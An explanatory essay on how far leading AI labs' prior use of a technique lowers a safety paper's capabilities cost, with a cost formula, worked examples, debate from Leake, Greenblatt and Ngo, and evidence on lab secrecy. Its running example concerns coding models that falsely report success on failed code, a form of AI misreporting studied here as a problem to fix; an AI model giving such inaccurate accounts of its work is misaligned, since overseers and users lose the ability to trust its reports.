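# How far leading AI labs' prior use of a technique lowers the capabilities cost of a safety paper

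## The argument that leading labs already have it

Research meant to make AI systems safer sometimes also makes them more capable. For example, training a language model not to invent facts tends to make it a more useful assistant, which is what AI companies are competing to build. Some researchers worry that publishing safety work may help developers build more powerful systems before anyone knows how to control them. Researchers who publish such work often respond that the leading companies already use the technique, so a paper about it does little harm.

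Suppose a university researcher studies coding models that report success when their code has failed. She adds a second model that reruns the code during training and penalises every false report. The trained model makes fewer false reports and also finishes more tasks, because it keeps working on those it would previously have reported as done. She is unsure whether to publish, but a colleague who used to work at a large AI company tells her not to worry because the big labs already do this.

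He may well be right about the labs, but whether that answers her question depends on which labs he means and who else will read the paper.

### What the words mean

A *safety paper* is published research intended to make AI systems safer, whatever its actual effects. *Safetywashing* (2024), a critique of AI safety benchmarks, describes work that is treated as safety research because a safety team or a famous safety researcher released it. Such work may be "one reframing and a new author list away" from looking like an ordinary capabilities paper.

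Capabilities are what a system can do across ordinary tasks, such as answering questions or writing code. The *capabilities cost* of a safety paper is the harm it does by helping someone build more capable AI sooner than they otherwise would. Authors sometimes acknowledge this cost. *The Expertise Problem* (2022) is a safety-motivated paper on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a model to give answers that people rate highly. Researchers still dispute whether RLHF has done more for safety or for capabilities. In a risk questionnaire in the appendix, the authors write that they hope to make RLHF work better on tasks that are hard to specify. They concede that improving reward models, the components that predict human ratings, may bring capability gains in state-of-the-art systems and hasten existential risk. They also write that the work does not directly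 advance capabilities on any applied task. These answers are compatible because the cost they describe comes from what other people go on to build.

The idea behind the term is older. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) call gains in general ability that are a side effect of improving a safety metric *capabilities externalities*. They note that a developer can raise a model's safety score alone or raise its general ability as well. In the second case, the effect on overall safety is unclear, because a more able system avoids more accidents but can also do more damage. For example, making a model more truthful can mean making it more honest or better calibrated (its confidence matches how often it is right), but it can also mean making it more accurate, which is a general capability. They advise researchers to measure a method's effect on both the safety metric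 and a standard measure of ability, such as accuracy on ImageNet, a large image-recognition test.

An externality in this sense is a property of the method, and it can be measured by training a model with the method and testing whether the model improves. The capabilities cost depends on who already has the method and what they would have done without the paper. The checking method makes the university researcher's coding model more capable no matter which companies use it, so her colleague's remark doesn't change that result. His remark is relevant to whether a better model in her laboratory leads to faster progress elsewhere.

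That step requires a *counterfactual*, the world in which the paper never appears. If a start-up would have worked out the checking method by June but instead reads about it in March, the paper gives it the method three months early. The estimate should count only those three months against the paper.

*Leaders* are the few companies with the most capable models when a paper is published. In recent years they have included OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. *Followers* are the developers behind them who can adopt published methods, such as a smaller company that releases open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and modify. *Prior use* means that a lab was already using the technique internally before the paper appeared. For example, a lab that has run the checking method on its own coding models since last year has prior use, but a lab that only discussed the idea, or tried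 it and gave up, does not.

### The argument in premises

The colleague's remark is short for something like this:

1. Some lab already uses the technique.
2. So the leaders use it.
3. A developer that already uses a technique learns nothing from a paper about it.
4. Only the leaders' progress matters for the harm in question.
5. So the paper speeds up nobody whose progress matters, and its capabilities cost is about zero.

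If the premises are true, the conclusion follows. The argument also rightly compares what a company does with the paper to what it would have done without it, since a paper isn't responsible for progress that would have happened anyway. Instead of claiming that the paper has no capabilities cost, a careful author can claim a *prior-use discount*, a reduction in the paper's estimated capabilities cost because of prior use. The size of that discount depends on how far each premise holds, so estimating it takes a formula rather than a yes or no. When people make this argument in conversation, they pass over three places where the premises may hold only in part.

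The colleague knows what one company did because he worked there, but his argument extends this to the leading labs in general. *On closed-door AI safety research*, an online post about why labs leave safety work unpublished, suggests several possible motives, including that a lab may want to keep a capability boost for itself. A commenter on the post adds that scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI on work that people cannot easily check) seems to make up a large share of the labs' safety research, and that labs probably don't want to publish it by default because it is so useful for capabilities. These are outsiders' guesses about motive. If they are right, there is a good deal of prior use that no outsider can see, which helps the colleague's case. But this secrecy also weakens his case, because it keeps the methods from a lab's rivals too.

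People who know something also tend to overestimate how many others know it. *We summarized the top info hazard articles*, a guide on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns of this "typical mind fallacy" when judging whether dangerous information is already common knowledge. A former employee is badly placed to judge this, because whatever his old team took for granted will feel to him like something the whole industry knows.

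This argument assumes that only the leading labs matter. The same assumption appears outside safety research. *Replacing thinking with tool usage enables reasoning in small language models* (2025), a capabilities paper, argues in its impact statement that most of the serious risks come from the capabilities and spread of the most powerful "frontier" models, and concludes that its own work on small models does not meaningfully add to the risk. It makes an exception for proliferation, meaning that more people get hold of capable systems, and expresses the hope that wider access does enough good to offset it. That exception concerns the developers behind the leaders. If their progress counts for anything, a paper can have a capabilities cost without helping any leader. People who accept the rest of the argument can disagree about how much that progress should count.

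A lab can use a technique every day without knowing why it works or where it breaks, so prior use doesn't show that the lab has nothing left to learn about it. The company in the example may have settled on the first version of the checking method that gave good results, while the university researcher compared a dozen versions and found that a cheap checker does as well as an expensive one. The company would then learn something from her paper even though it already used the method.

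*From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026), a paper from a neighbouring field, makes the same form of argument with more care. It studies how fragile AI search engines are when people try to influence what they cite. The paper acknowledges that manipulators could repurpose its methods, but justifies publication partly on the grounds that the threat is already commercial. Its own evidence shows that providers sell such services and that markets exist for accounts and postings. It adds that would-be manipulators can already buy or observe the know-how, so the measurements are worth more to defenders. Even so, the paper withholds the content templates and other tools that would make misuse easier. If existing use had removed all the risk of publishing, there would have been no reason to withhold anything.

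Their position is also stronger than that of the researcher with the coding model, because a manipulator can pay for the service, but a follower usually can't buy a training method that a leader keeps in-house.

### Leake's objection

The standard objection comes from Tamsin Leake's *Please stop publishing ideas/insights/research about AI*, posted on 2 May 2024 on LessWrong, a forum where many people who work on AI risk write. Leake holds that almost any idea about AI does more for people trying to build superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) than for the much smaller number trying to make it safe, and that researchers should share such ideas only in private, if at all. Leake anticipates the excuse that an idea is "already out there". The post answers that an idea can be partly out there, and that if it is 85% of the way, nobody should bring it to 87%.

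The percentages are figurative and have no unit, but they illustrate a fair point about margins. Moving from 85% to 87% covers two of the remaining fifteen points, or about 13%. Rounding "mostly out there" up to "out there" drops the remainder, which an estimate of the paper's capabilities cost should include.

Leake's percentage measures attention. In the ship example, people could already look the concept up, and the harm comes from their thinking about it more often. Leake argues that hardly anyone gives most of their attention to the concepts that would help them most, so a reminder can redirect effort. Nick Bostrom had already named this effect an *attention hazard* in *Information Hazards* (2011). He defined it as a risk that grows when someone merely draws attention to potent ideas or data, even if these are already "known". A person with harmful aims faces countless possible routes,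 he explains, and a discussion that singles out the few potent ones saves that person most of the searching.

When one or more companies use a technique in secret, the rest of the world may not have it. Leake's objection about attention therefore applies only partly to the prior-use argument. A leader that runs the checking method every day already gives it plenty of attention, and a paper will add little. The objection is stronger for a company where one team uses the method and four others have never looked at it. For a follower that has never heard of the method, the added attention matters less than the method itself, which the paper reveals. The prior-use argument does not apply to that follower.

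Leake also concludes from the 85% image that only the direction of an effect matters, so a small push towards capabilities is no more acceptable than a large one. This rule is hard to use, and one reply to Leake's post objected that a limit of zero forbids doing anything, including talking about AI in a group. Weighing harms against benefits requires knowing the size of the push, so the 85% image, read as a claim about size, is more useful than the rule. Silence also has risks. Bostrom notes that clumsy attempts to suppress an idea often backfire, because an adversary who notices the concealment infers that the idea is valuable.

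Other replies argued that ideas are easy to come by, but that it is hard to know which are correct, so researchers at the top companies ignore most ideas except those backed by strong experimental evidence or a respected name. This is a pretty convincing defence of posting untested ideas, but a much weaker one for publishing a paper with good experiments, because the experiments help show which ideas are correct.

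Researchers can still worry too much about publishing. *The Security Mindset, S-Risk and Publishing Prosaic Alignment Research* urges caution, but its author later added a note softening the post, having come to agree with Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, that someone so new to the field could not judge how dangerous a given piece of research was. Comments under the post add that newcomers greatly overrate the harm their work could do, and that the anxiety drives some of them away. This is a reason to expect little harm from a beginner's paper, whether or not leading labs already use the technique. It is also in tension with the argument from prior use, because a technique that leading labs already spend computing power on is probably a good one, and most published ideas never pass that test. The colleague's remark therefore lowers the estimated capabilities gain for the leaders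 and, if anything, raises it for followers who lack the method.

### What the paper can still do

A paper on a technique that leading labs already use may still help some developer in four ways. It can validate a direction by showing a lab which of its many candidate projects deserves staff and computing power. The prompt "let's think step by step" did this when it motivated new training techniques, according to *Differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities*. A paper can also prove that something is possible, which makes it more likely that someone else will try it and succeed, as Bostrom observes of the nuclear bomb. A detailed write-up lowers *replication cost*, the staff time, computing power and failed attempts that a developer needs to reproduce the result. Finally, a paper can revive a shelved idea, for instance when a lab that had judged a safety technique too expensive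 to run (a situation *On closed-door AI safety research* also raises) reads about a cheaper way to do it.

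## How to write the estimate down

Writing the estimate as a formula shows which part of a paper's capabilities cost falls because of the colleague's remark, and by how much. The formula and all the example numbers are this reference's illustrations and don't come from any published estimate.

The unit is days of *head start*, meaning how many more days of progress a developer has made than it would have if the paper didn't exist. If a company reads the university researcher's paper on checking coding models and has a model on 1 June that it would otherwise have had on 11 June, its head start is ten days.

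### Building the formula

Take a single developer, and suppose that no outsider knows whether it already uses the technique. If it doesn't, the paper gives it a gain of *a* days. If it does, it may still learn a little, for instance about cheaper checkers. Call that smaller gain *r*, and call the probability of prior use *u*. The head start to expect is then

(1 − u)a + u·r

If the gain is ten days, the smaller gain is one day and the probability of prior use is 90%, the estimate is 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9 days. If *r* were zero, as the colleague's remark implies, the estimate would be one day.

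There are several leading labs, and the colleague has worked at only one of them. It is simplest to let *u* be the average probability of prior use across these labs. If there are three, and the researcher is certain that one has used the technique and 60% sure that each of the others has, *u* is about 0.73. Outsiders have to infer these probabilities from indirect signs, so their estimates will often be rough.

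Followers get a term of their own, which doesn't contain *u*. The two groups also need weights, since a day of progress by one group may be more dangerous than a day by the other. With L for leaders and F for followers, the whole estimate is

C = wL[(1 − u)aL + u·rL] + wF·aF

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the first example |
|---|---|---|
| C | capabilities cost, in weighted days of head start | 4.33 |
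| u | probability that leaders already use the technique | 0.9 |
| aL | gain of a leader that lacks the technique | 10 days |
| rL | leader residual: what a leader that already uses it still gains | 1 day |
| aF | gain of followers, who lack it | 10 days |
| wL, wF | weights of the two groups, which add up to 1 | 0.7 and 0.3 |

The weights add up to 1, so C is a weighted average of the two groups' head starts, measured in days. Every benefit a paper gives a developer is counted in one of the three gains. For example, a leader's gain from reviving a shelved idea belongs in aL, and the time a follower saves on replication belongs in aF.

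### A first example

Suppose the university researcher thinks her paper would put any developer without the checking method ten days ahead. If no company had the method, the capabilities cost would be 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 10, or ten days.

After her colleague's remark, she puts the probability that the leaders already use the method at 90%, and guesses that they would still learn a day's worth from her comparison of different checkers. The leaders' term falls to 0.7 × 1.9 = 1.33 days, and the followers' term stays at 0.3 × 10 = 3 days. The total is 4.33 days, so the prior-use discount is a bit under 60%.

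A common shortcut is to multiply the whole cost by 1 − u, which gives one day and a discount of 90%. Most of the difference (2.7 of the 3.33 days) comes from applying the leaders' probability of prior use to the followers as well. The rest comes from leaving out what the leaders can still learn. The shortcut would be right if the leaders learned nothing and the followers gained nothing, didn't count, or were as likely as the leaders to have the method already. That last condition is hard to believe of a method that the leaders keep secret.

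The table below changes one input at a time and keeps the others as in the example.

| Change to the first example | C |
|---|---|
| None | 4.33 |
| The researcher is certain that every leader uses the method (u = 1) | 3.70 |
| She is certain about one leader of three and 60% sure of the others (u = 0.73) | 5.38 |
| Followers gain five days instead of ten | 2.83 |
| Followers' progress has a weight of 0.1 instead of 0.3 | 2.71 |

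Even being certain that the leading labs had already used the technique would lower her estimate by only 0.63 days. Learning that followers would gain five days rather than ten would change it more. Someone who is already 90% sure of prior use should probably ask what a smaller company would do with the paper instead of asking former employees more about the leading labs.

### Prior use as evidence that the technique works

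The first example took the ten days as given. But before a technique has a track record, its author often doesn't know how much it is worth, and learning that leading labs use it is evidence about that too.

Suppose another researcher has an untested idea for a training method and thinks it has a 30% chance of working. If it works, it is worth 20 days to any developer that lacks it, and otherwise it is worth nothing. The expected gain is therefore 0.3 × 20, or six days. If he assumes that nobody has the method, the capabilities cost of publishing is 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 6, which is also six days.

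He then learns that all the leaders use the method, so *u* is 1. If they have nothing left to learn, rL is 0 and the leaders' term disappears. But their use also suggests that the method works. If this convinces him, the followers' gain rises from six days to the full 20, and the cost is 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 20, which is still six days. The prior-use discount is therefore zero, because the leaders' share of the cost has fallen from 4.2 days to nothing while the followers' share has risen from 1.8 days to six.

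The two totals match because the chance that the method works happens to equal the followers' weight, 0.3. If he had started out 90% confident, the cost would have fallen from 18 days to 6. If he had started at 10%, it would have risen from 2 days to 6. With these assumptions, prior use lowers the estimate only when the author's initial confidence in the technique is higher than the followers' weight. The university researcher has run her experiments and knows that her method works, so she learns little about its value from her colleague's remark, and the first example fits her case. Someone with an untested idea who hears that "the big labs already do this" has a reason to take the idea more seriously, including as a risk.

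Both totals assume that followers adopt what they read. Many won't, because a small company has a limited budget for trying things and sees a great many papers, most of which lead nowhere. If only half of the followers would try the method, the cost in this example falls from 5.1 days to 3 when the news arrives. However, if the author defends publication by revealing in the paper that the leading labs already use the method, he gives followers a good reason to try it, which makes the assumption of full adoption more realistic.

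A leader's prior use of a technique also doesn't prove that it raises capabilities. A leader might run the checking method because it reduces false reports, even if it does nothing for the model's general ability. Suppose a leader would adopt a technique 80% of the time if it raised capabilities and 10% of the time if it didn't. If the author initially gave the technique a 30% chance of raising capabilities, then learning that leaders use it should raise his estimate, by Bayes' rule, to 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.07), or about 77%. The followers' gain is then about 15.5 days and the cost about 4.6 days.

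The same reasoning applies in reverse to aL, the gain of a leader that lacks the technique. A leader may lack the technique because its staff tried it and it didn't help. On the same percentages, a technique that the leaders don't use has only a 9% chance of raising capabilities, so aL is about 1.7 days, not 6. An author who allowed for this before knowing anything about the labs would put *u* at 0.31 and the cost at about 2.6 days. Learning that the leaders do use the technique would then raise the estimate to 4.6 days. I think this is the formula's most surprising result, but it holds only if the leaders have had the idea, because the absence of a new idea from the labs is no evidence against it.

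### How long a head start lasts

So far, C measures the size of a head start when a developer adopts the technique, but not how long the head start lasts.

The start-up in the earlier example reads about the checking method in March but would have worked it out by June. From March to June, it is ten days ahead of where it would have been without the paper. In June it would have found the method and gained the same ten days, so from then on its models are the same as they would have been. If a developer would have found a technique anyway, adopting it earlier therefore gives a temporary head start, unless the gains compound or the developer crosses a dangerous threshold while it is ahead.

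Gains compound when better models speed up the research that produces the next ones. Suppose the improved coding model makes the start-up's own researchers 2% faster. Over the ninety days from March to June, they do 1.8 extra days of work. They keep that gain after June, unlike the ten days, which were temporary.

The lasting part grows with the time the developer would otherwise have needed to find the method. If the leading labs keep the method so secret that the start-up would have taken two years to find it, the same 2% adds up to more than 14 days, more than the original ten. Secrecy at the leading labs can therefore raise a paper's capabilities cost, because followers would otherwise have gone without the method for longer.

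Recent economic models of AI development include this kind of compounding. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), a lab does capability research with its current best model, so a stronger model speeds up research. Progress depends on the lab's accumulated research capacity, or "research clock". In the paper's scenario, computing power for research doubles every six months, but research capacity doubles only every twelve because it grows with the square root of computing power.

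That clock means a head start can shrink in calendar time as research speeds up for other reasons, even if the lead in research stays the same. If a developer has done 1.8 extra days of research and labs work twice as fast a year later, its lead is then only about 0.9 calendar days. In the paper's scenario, halving the computing power for capability research delays completion by only 4.1 months. A related paper, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), assumes the whole period would last 18 months at full speed, ending with a model that surpasses human scientists in every field. A safety paper that changes a lab's research effort by a percent or two for a few months will therefore move the end date by very little. These models use assumed parameters, and nobody has tested them against a real takeoff.

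People who work on AI risk disagree about whether early gains compound. Some argue that progress now uses up the easy improvements, so that later progress is slower and less abrupt. If they are right, a head start fades faster than I have suggested, and it might even be welcome. Richard Ngo, a researcher who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, disputes this argument in *What just happened?* (2026). He writes that the most obvious model is that things take time, so doing some of them earlier lets people do more later. He accepts that a bottleneck could override this, but he complains that safety researchers assume a bottleneck in whichever input they aren't working on, then find reasons to speed up that input too, until no input is left to be the bottleneck. I find this convincing as a rule for estimates. Someone who claims that a paper's head start will vanish should name what will hold the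 developer back, and it should be something nobody is working to remove.

A temporary head start also matters if something irreversible happens while it lasts. If the start-up was going to build a model in May that could help someone carry out a serious cyberattack, the paper brings that model forward by up to ten days, and catching up in June doesn't undo any harm done in the meantime. A leading lab close to the most dangerous capabilities loses time for safety work. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, knowledge from safety research accumulates and lowers the danger at every later level of capability, so a lab that reaches a given level earlier has less of that knowledge when it gets there.

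The days lost at the end are also the most valuable. Both papers draw on a scenario in which labs give 5% of their computing power to safety, and the amount of computing power in that 5% doubles every six months. Losing the last ten days of the 18 months removes less than 2% of the time but about 4% of the safety computing.

Adjusting the gains brings both effects into the formula. Suppose the start-up has a 5% chance of crossing the threshold that matters between March and June. If it does, it gets there ten days early; otherwise, only the lasting 1.8 days count. The gain to use is 0.05 × 10 + 0.95 × 1.8, or about 2.2 days instead of ten. Most of the head start disappears from the estimate for a developer that is far from any threshold and would soon have found the technique anyway, but the estimate should keep nearly all of it for a developer close to a threshold.

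### How large the numbers can be

The examples used gains of 10 and 20 days to make the arithmetic easy to follow. Those gains are far too high for a typical safety paper, at least for the leading labs.

In reply to Leake's post, Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, noted that more than ten times as many people seemed to be working directly on capabilities as on safety. He argued that if safety researchers are just as good, moving all of them to capabilities full time would speed up capabilities progress by less than 10%. Safety work that helps capabilities by accident should do much less than that. But publishing less could slow safety work a great deal. If it halved the speed of that work, the field would lose half its safety progress to avoid a small fraction of a 10% speed-up in capabilities.

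Ten percent of a year is about 36 days, which is the most the whole safety field could add to a year of progress if it worked only on capabilities. A single paper that put all the leaders ten days ahead would account for more than a quarter of that. If the field publishes a thousand papers a year, and together they do a tenth as much for capabilities as full-time capabilities work would, the average paper moves the frontier by about five minutes. The thousand and the tenth are guesses, but even if they make this average a hundred times too low, the true average is still under a day.

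The ceiling is probably lower than 10%, since adding researchers to a crowded field gives diminishing returns. If research speed depended on the number of researchers the way it depends on computing power in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, 10% more researchers would speed up research by about 5%.

The ceiling also depends on who is counted as a capabilities researcher. An older essay, *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, written when OpenAI had about 400 staff, estimated roughly 300 capabilities researchers for every researcher on the safety of highly general AI, which puts the ceiling at a little over one day a year. But it counted perhaps 100,000 people across all of machine learning, most of whom were not trying to build the most capable systems. Greenblatt's figure counts people who are, so it is better for estimating gains by leaders, though neither figure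 is current.

Headcount limits how far safety papers can move the frontier, and so limits aL and rL, but it doesn't limit aF in the same way. A follower that reads how to do something the leaders did last year is catching up, and the number of people who did the original work doesn't cap how much time the follower saves. If fifty researchers at a leading lab spent a year on a method, a good description of it could save a small company months. So Greenblatt's argument makes a large gain for the leaders implausible but barely changes the followers' term.

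Someone objected to Greenblatt that some safety work, with RLHF as the standard example, helps capabilities far more than its share of researchers would suggest. He was sceptical of the example. He agreed that the argument would fail if safety researchers produced advances that nobody else would have produced soon, and that did much more for capability and profit than the work of people aiming at those things, but he thought this was not the case. He did think it plausible that people who care about safety had sped up AI, mainly by doing capabilities research themselves.

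Ngo's essay is the strongest recent case for the other side. He argues that alignment researchers played a major role in advancing the frontier at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic over the past decade, so the distinction between alignment and capabilities research lost most of its meaning. If so, a headcount understates what some of those researchers contributed. Much of what he describes, though, is engineering inside companies, such as scaling up language models and building the system that became ChatGPT. That shows that people with safety motives can matter a lot to a lab that employs them, but it is weaker evidence that a paper by someone outside the labs will matter to them.

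Both sides could be right, because a few papers can have very large effects even when the average is small. A thousand papers that add up to four days could include one that accounts for three and a half days. The average is a sensible starting point for a paper with no measured effect on capabilities. The university researcher can't start there, because her own experiments show that the checked model finishes more tasks.

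Ngo would distrust her numbers anyway. He compares arguments about marginal effects to a promise to ride a stock-market bubble and sell before it bursts, and he thinks it is easy to find a future in which one's own work does no harm. A formula doesn't prevent this, since the author picks the inputs. It helps a little to choose them before working out the total, and to show them to someone who has no stake in the paper. That person can then say that 0.9 looks too high, or ask why followers would gain only ten days. It is harder to question a remark like "the big labs already do this" in the same way.

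## How to tell whether leading labs already use a technique

In the formula, the colleague's remark affects *u*, the average probability that the leading labs already use the technique. To estimate *u*, the university researcher has to decide what would count as using her checking method, then look for evidence about companies that mostly prefer not to discuss how they train their models.

### A scale of prior use

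People say "the labs already do this" to mean anything from one lab having discussed an idea to every leading lab training its products that way. The table covers this range in six steps. It assumes three leading labs and reuses the numbers from the first example, in which a leading lab gains ten days from the paper if it doesn't have the technique and one day if it does. "In production" means a lab uses the technique to train or run the models it releases.

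| Step | What has happened | u | Leaders' average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idea known | Staff at a leading lab have discussed it | 0 | about 10 days |
| Tried small | One lab has run a small experiment | 0 | up to 10 days |
| Shelved | One lab tried it and gave up | 0 | 0 to 10 days |
| Used by one team | One team at one lab relies on it | 0.33 | 8.3 days |
| In production at one lab | One lab's released models depend on it | 0.33 | 7 days |
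| In production at all leaders | All three labs' released models depend on it | 1 | 1 day |

The first three steps don't count as prior use, so *u* stays at zero, but they change aL, the gain of a leader that lacks the technique. A lab that only knows the idea gets nearly the full gain, because it has no evidence that the idea works. A lab whose small trial went well would probably have scaled the method up soon, so the paper only helps it do so sooner. If a lab shelved the method because of its cost, it may gain the full ten days from a paper about a cheap checker. If it did so because the method stopped helping on larger models, a paper that covers only small ones probably gives it no gain.

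The fourth and fifth steps give the same *u* but different leader residuals. A coding team that uses the checking method may never have told the team that trains the company's general assistant about it. The fourth row assumes that such a lab would still gain five days from the paper.

The colleague worked at one lab, and his remark would be natural whether only that lab uses the method or all three do. If he is right about that lab and the other two lack the method, the researcher's estimate of the capabilities cost falls from ten days to 7.9 days. If all three have it in production, the estimate falls to 3.7 days.

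She also has to decide what "this" refers to. Suppose his old employer tested its models' code with an ordinary test suite but never trained a second model as a checker. He could fairly say that the lab checks its coding models, but the lab would still learn something from her paper. It helps to write the paper's main finding in one sentence and ask whether the lab already had that finding.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic said about R1

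The best public example comes from January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 and a paper on how it was trained. R1 is a reasoning model, which works through a problem in a long written "chain of thought" before it answers. OpenAI had released a preview of its own reasoning model, o1, the previous September, but had kept the method to itself. Mark Chen, a research executive at OpenAI, congratulated DeepSeek on X and wrote that its paper showed the company had independently found some of the core ideas that OpenAI had found on the way to o1.

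In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, published the same month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, similarly listed Anthropic among the companies that had found that reinforcement learning on chains of thought greatly improves performance on tasks like mathematics and competitive programming. He described R1 as essentially a replication of o1.

OpenAI's claim is easier to believe than Anthropic's because OpenAI had released a reasoning model four months earlier. Anthropic had not yet released one, so readers had only Amodei's word. Anthropic released its first the following month, which makes it unlikely that the work began with DeepSeek's paper. Amodei didn't say in his essay how far along Anthropic was. He wrote that every company was still spending little on this stage of training, which would fit anything from a promising trial to a method nearly in production.

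Amodei was more guarded about DeepSeek's earlier model, V3. He credited its engineers with "genuine and impressive innovations" in efficiency. They had improved the management of the key-value cache, the memory a model keeps of the text it has already processed, and had pushed further a design called mixture of experts, in which only part of the model works on each piece of text. He wrote that American companies would soon apply these methods, to the extent that they "haven't already discovered them". He therefore claimed prior use of one DeepSeek technique but left it open for others, so his statements don't show that American labs already had everything DeepSeek published.

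Amodei also had a reason to make R1 look unremarkable. His essay defends export controls on chips, and some people had taken DeepSeek's success as proof that the controls had failed. A commenter on *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*, a LessWrong post about the essay, asked whether R1-Zero had already been obvious to the big labs or whether Amodei was deliberately playing it down. R1-Zero is a version of R1 that DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning without first showing it worked examples of reasoning. The team behind ARC-AGI, a benchmark of reasoning puzzles, thought it significantly more important than R1. The essay never mentions R1-Zero, so it can't answer the commenter's question, and neither can Chen's phrase "some of the core ideas".

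Executives usually claim prior use of a technique after a rival has published it, when having known already makes them look good. They rarely say that a paper surprised them. The claim is therefore more credible if the company had put something on record before the paper came out, as OpenAI had with o1, or if it soon ships a product that it must have started building before then.

R1's publication also gave many smaller developers a way to build reasoning models, and neither statement bears on that.

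### What other evidence is worth

A lab's own papers and system cards (the reports companies publish about a model's training and safety tests) are the most direct evidence. Occasionally a company says which techniques it uses, as when Anthropic disclosed that it uses inoculation prompting, in which the training instructions openly permit a bad behaviour so that the model doesn't learn it as a general habit. More often a paper shows only that a research team tried a technique, which puts it on the second or fourth step of the scale.

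The lack of any public mention of a technique can be weak evidence that a lab doesn't use it. Suppose a lab publicly mentions one in five of the techniques it uses. An outsider who starts with a 50% probability that the lab uses the checking method, and then finds no mention of it, should lower that probability only to about 44%, because the lab probably wouldn't have mentioned the method even if it used it.

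Customer documentation describes what a model does but rarely how the company got it to do that. For example, a manual might state that a coding model reruns its code before reporting success, but a researcher couldn't tell from this whether the company penalised false reports in training or just added an instruction to the model's prompt.

Job adverts and patents mostly concern the lower steps. A company that advertises for engineers to build "verifier models" intends to work on something like the checking method, but it may not get there for a year, or at all. Patent applications usually become public about eighteen months after filing, and companies file them for many ideas they never use. A company that wants to keep a training method secret has good reason not to patent it, since a patent must describe the invention.

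The researcher can also test the leading labs' models directly, for example by giving each one a hundred impossible coding tasks and counting how often it falsely reports success. If one model almost never does, its developer may use her method, but it may instead have better training data or a different method with the same effect. Developers also sometimes train on the output of a rival's model, so a model can show the effects of a technique that only the rival has used. Even when a company releases its model's weights, outsiders can't learn everything about how it was trained. Amodei notes that others could verify the size of DeepSeek's model but not how much text DeepSeek had trained it on.

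### Why labs keep it quiet

Most of the evidence is thin because the companies choose to limit what they publish. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, had made it harder for its researchers to publish. The newspaper's sources were seven current and former DeepMind scientists, who described stricter vetting and more bureaucracy, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). According to details reproduced in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), DeepMind holds back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months, and authors often have to convince several colleagues that publishing is worthwhile. One researcher could not imagine the company now releasing the 2017 transformer papers, which introduced the design that nearly all language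 models use.

ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* adds that DeepMind blocks some papers outright, including those with sensitive information about Gemini, Google's main family of models. DeepMind says it still shares a great deal of research under the changed policy. The embargo affects estimates of *u* because a DeepMind paper that appears in October may describe what the lab was doing in April, and the lab may since have adopted something else that it won't describe until spring.

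The filter also skews what labs do publish. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* says that DeepMind held back work that showed Google's models performing worse than others, and work that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's models. A technique that fixes an embarrassing fault is hard to publish without admitting the fault. For example, a company that describes the checking method also tells its customers that its coding model used to claim success when it had failed.

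Labs also withhold safety work for better reasons. If a method makes models both safer and more capable, a company may keep it private to avoid helping careless competitors. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI engineer, wrote in July 2025 that much of the company's safety work was unpublished. Some of it stays internal because papers take time to write, and outsiders can't see unpublished work whatever the reason.

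There is little sign that labs became more open in 2026. In January, Semafor's *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress* reported that companies were withholding research they might once have shared, and that this was slowing the exchange of ideas. In September, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised independence to outside evaluators, including "embedded" ones who work inside a lab to examine its models. Embedded evaluators could, in principle, report which techniques a lab uses. But in October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators publish, to protect their trade secrets.

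The companies dispute part of this. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before decide what to publish, though it reserves the right to approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said that it doesn't ask to approve the full text but does redact confidential information, and that evaluators may disclose whether it made major redactions. Such a disclosure shows that the company withheld something but doesn't reveal what it was. The companies were also discussing a rule that would stop an evaluator embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. The rule would protect trade secrets but leave fewer people able to compare what two labs do.

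Joshua Achiam, formerly OpenAI's chief futurist, predicted in a talk released in November 2026 that confidentiality will protect technology less well than it used to. ITmedia's *AI時代は「技術を隠す」戦略が通用しない*, which reports the talk, says that AI systems have already reached some unpublished scientific findings without help. If they come to do the same with training methods, a technique used at one leading lab would more often be used at the others, and followers would find it sooner. Both changes would lower a paper's capabilities cost.

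### Former staff

Someone like the colleague is often the best source an outsider has, but people who have left a lab aren't free to say everything. In October 2026 Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist who had just resigned from DeepMind, published a clause from a confidentiality agreement he had signed in 2024. He wrote that it "forbids any criticism forever". According to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag*, a Google executive then told staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who leave. In November the company removed the post-employment restriction for new hires but did not change existing contracts.

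Non-disparagement clauses make outsiders more likely to hear that a lab uses a safety technique than that it shelved one. A former employee can safely say that the lab uses the technique, because that is hardly criticism, but it is riskier to say that the lab tried it and dropped it to save money. Prior use and a shelved project lead to quite different estimates of a safety paper's capabilities cost.

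Former staff's knowledge also goes out of date. If someone left a lab two years ago, their team may since have abandoned the method, or all the other teams may have adopted it.

### Asking an insider

Suppose the researcher has no colleague to rely on and starts with a probability of 0.5 that a particular lab uses her method. She describes it to an acquaintance who works there, and he says it won't surprise anyone.

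He might say this about a method that his lab uses, but he might also say it about one that just sounds obvious. Suppose he would say it 60% of the time if the lab used the method and 30% of the time if it didn't. The remark is then twice as likely if the technique is in use, and by Bayes' rule the probability becomes

0.5 × 0.6 / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.67

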